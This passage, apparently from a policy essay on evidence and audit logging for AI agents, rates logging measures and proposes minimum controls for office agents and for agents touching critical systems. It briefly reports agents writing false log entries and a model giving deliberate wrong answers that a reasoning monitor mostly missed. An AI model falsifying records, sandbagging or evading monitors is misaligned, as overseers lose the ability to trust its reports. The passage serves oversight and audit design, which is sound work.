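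Proposed Rule 707 would increase the difference in how courts treat the log entry and the report. It would apply to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The court would then admit the evidence only if it was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule probably wouldn't cover the log entry, because an ordinary witness could testify that a file was opened. It could cover the report's claim that refunds.py lets a customer collect the same refund twice, because courts expect that kind of opinion to come from an expert.

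The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. It is not in force. If it passes every remaining stage, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest under the statutory timetable for changing the rules. Before planning around it, lawyers should check whether the rules committee has revised or dropped it.

### What each measure would prove

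A court or regulator may accept a record that an auditor should still doubt, so this table rates the main measures by how much they would help an auditor who does not trust the operator. "Strong" means the measure works even if the operator wants to cheat, "partial" means it works only under some conditions, and "none" means it adds nothing. In the column on capacity to misrepresent, the ratings show how well each measure limits that capacity.

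| Measure | Form | Completeness | Custody | Capacity to misrepresent | Truth of content | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain operator logs | Partial: depends on the harness | Partial: only some gaps leave signs | None | None | Partial: the harness records calls as they happen | In general use |
| Standard log formats | Strong | Partial: missing fields and links are easier to spot | None | None | None | OpenTelemetry in use but unfinished; audit formats are drafts |
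| Hash-chained logs | Partial: entries need a fixed layout | Partial: exposes careless deletions | Partial: fails if someone rebuilds the chain | Partial: same weakness | None | Software available |
| Outside anchoring | None | Partial: exposes later deletions, not unlogged events | Strong after each anchor | Strong after each anchor, none before | None | Timestamping services established; agent tools new |
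| Receiver receipts | Partial: covers the request and outcome | Partial: only participating services | Strong | Strong, unless the service colludes | Strong for what the service received | Ordinary service logs common; signed receipts rare |
| Hardware attestation | Partial: identifies the program | Partial: if nothing bypasses the logger | Partial: weak if the operator owns the server | Partial: same weakness | Partial: shows what ran, not whether its statements are true | Hardware available; agent systems mostly prototypes |
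| Raw chain-of-thought access | None | Partial: restores what summaries omit | None | Partial: removes the summariser, but not the model's control | Partial: varies by model and task | Pilots and invited reviews |
| On-site investigators | Partial: can ask for missing fields | Strong if they draw their own samples | Partial: the operator holds the originals | Partial: depends on their terms | Partial: can compare records and run tests | Rare, mostly by invitation |

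Several of these ratings are open to dispute. Supporters of standard formats could object to the "none" rating for capacity to misrepresent, because Sharif's format has an optional field for the software that wrote each entry. If the field is empty, the reader must assume that the agent recorded its own actions. This disclosure is useful, but it doesn't make it any harder for the agent to misrepresent events. Sharif's hash chain does better, and it has its own row because a format can exist without a hash chain.

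Anchoring is rated "none" for truth because it doesn't hinder an agent that writes a false entry during the run, as agents did in the OpenAI incident. It could reasonably get some credit for making cover-ups by people harder, since an operator that must send out a hash every ten seconds has little time to invent a story and often won't yet know which entries will matter. Bengio and colleagues describe one IBM framework as making logs "tamper-proof" with an anchored chain of evidence. "Tamper-proof" is too strong for any of these measures, since the operator can always destroy its copy of the log.

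The rating for the truth of receipts is probably the most generous. A payment service's receipt is very good evidence that it received an instruction to pay £500, and fairly good evidence that the money moved. It doesn't establish that anyone had authorised the payment, or that the agent gave a truthful reason for it.

Hardware attestation might deserve a "strong" rating for custody when the operator only rents the server from a large cloud company. But an auditor can't always confirm where a server is.

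Researchers could reasonably rate the raw chain of thought anywhere from "none" to "strong". It revealed the agents' falsified records in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI's monitor missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate wrong answers. Developers have reasons to restrict access to it besides the fear that competitors will copy their models; Davies and Bearman note that it sometimes contains dangerous information.

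The ratings for on-site investigators assume that the company invited them. Officials who can copy files, seal rooms and fine a company for misleading answers would deserve a better rating for custody. However, they would still arrive after the event, and sealing a server can't recover data deleted before they arrived.

No measure in the table is strong in every column, and their weaknesses differ, so an operator should combine them. Receipts, for example, would record what reached the service, but the instructions that led to it would appear only in the operator's log.

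### A minimum for an office agent

Consider an agent that sorts a team's e-mail, arranges meetings and drafts documents. People can undo most of its mistakes, and the operator is usually the only one who audits it. The operator has little reason to deceive itself, so the measures should deal mainly with missing records and unreliable reports:

- **Full logging of calls, arguments, results and subagent sessions.** Some tools leave out the contents by default, and nobody can reconstruct them later. The log should also include the instructions and the versions of the model and harness.
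- **A copy that the agent cannot edit.** A separate account or machine is enough, and it also protects the log if the laptop fails.
- **Retention for six months.** People may not notice a wrong appointment or a missing e-mail within 30 days. The logs will contain private correspondence, so the operator should limit who can read them and delete them on time.
- **A named person who answers for the agent.** Somebody has to decide what it may do and act on what the checks find.
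- **A monthly check of 30 randomly chosen final reports against the log.** If all 30 are accurate, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of that month's reports were false. Comparing some sent messages and calendar changes with the e-mail provider's own records would test the log as well.

This set leaves out anchoring, attestation and access to raw reasoning because they would protect outsiders against the operator, and no outsiders rely on this log. If the company starts selling the agent's work to customers, it should add a hash chain with an outside anchor, because customers have no other way to tell whether the company rewrote the log after a complaint.

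### A minimum for an agent with access to critical systems

An agent that can make large payments, delete production databases or change settings at a power company needs more. A single false or missing entry could conceal serious harm, and the operator may want to conceal it too. The operator should keep all the measures for an office agent and add these:

1. **Save the log entry before the action runs, or block the action.** Otherwise the most damaging action could be the one with no record. Sharif's draft would require an earlier entry for any action by a high-risk system that changes something outside it. The drawback is that a broken log server will stop the agent, so the operator needs a way for people to take over.
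2. **Anchor the log outside the company.** The interval between anchors should be no longer than the period of activity the operator could afford to have in doubt. For payments, that may be a few seconds. The people who administer the log should not hold its signing key.
3. **Get records directly from the services that the agent uses.** Few of them issue signed receipts, but banks and cloud companies keep logs, and the contract can require them to send these straight to the auditor. The auditor should compare every payment, deletion and change of permission with them.
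4. **Have people approve dangerous actions with credentials the agent can't use.** The approval should cover the exact command. A line in the log that reads "approved by manager" is weak evidence if the agent could have written it.
5. **Test the logger regularly with known calls, and keep the results.** This finds faults before an incident. It also gives an engineer a factual basis for a certificate under Rule 902(13), which would be much harder to prepare a year later.
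6. **Arrange for the raw reasoning to survive an incident.** An operator with an open-weight model can store it. Other operators should ask the provider to preserve it on request and show it to a qualified investigator. It may be the only record of why the agent acted.
7. **Agree on investigators' access before anything goes wrong.** The terms should let them draw their own samples, rerun the agent on the same model and publish findings that the operator dislikes. OpenAI's investigators could not run the research model, which left the agents' motives partly unresolved.

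This list omits hardware attestation because, for most such agents, outside services already record the actions that matter. Attestation becomes worth the expense when an agent can do serious damage on a machine that no outside service monitors, such as a server that controls factory equipment. The operator should then attest the logging software first, and run it on hardware that somebody else controls.

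An operator that can't introduce everything at once should start with the first two measures, since the log should be hard to erase before audits become more frequent. Until the third is also in place, the operator should not let the agent make payments or deletions without a person's approval.
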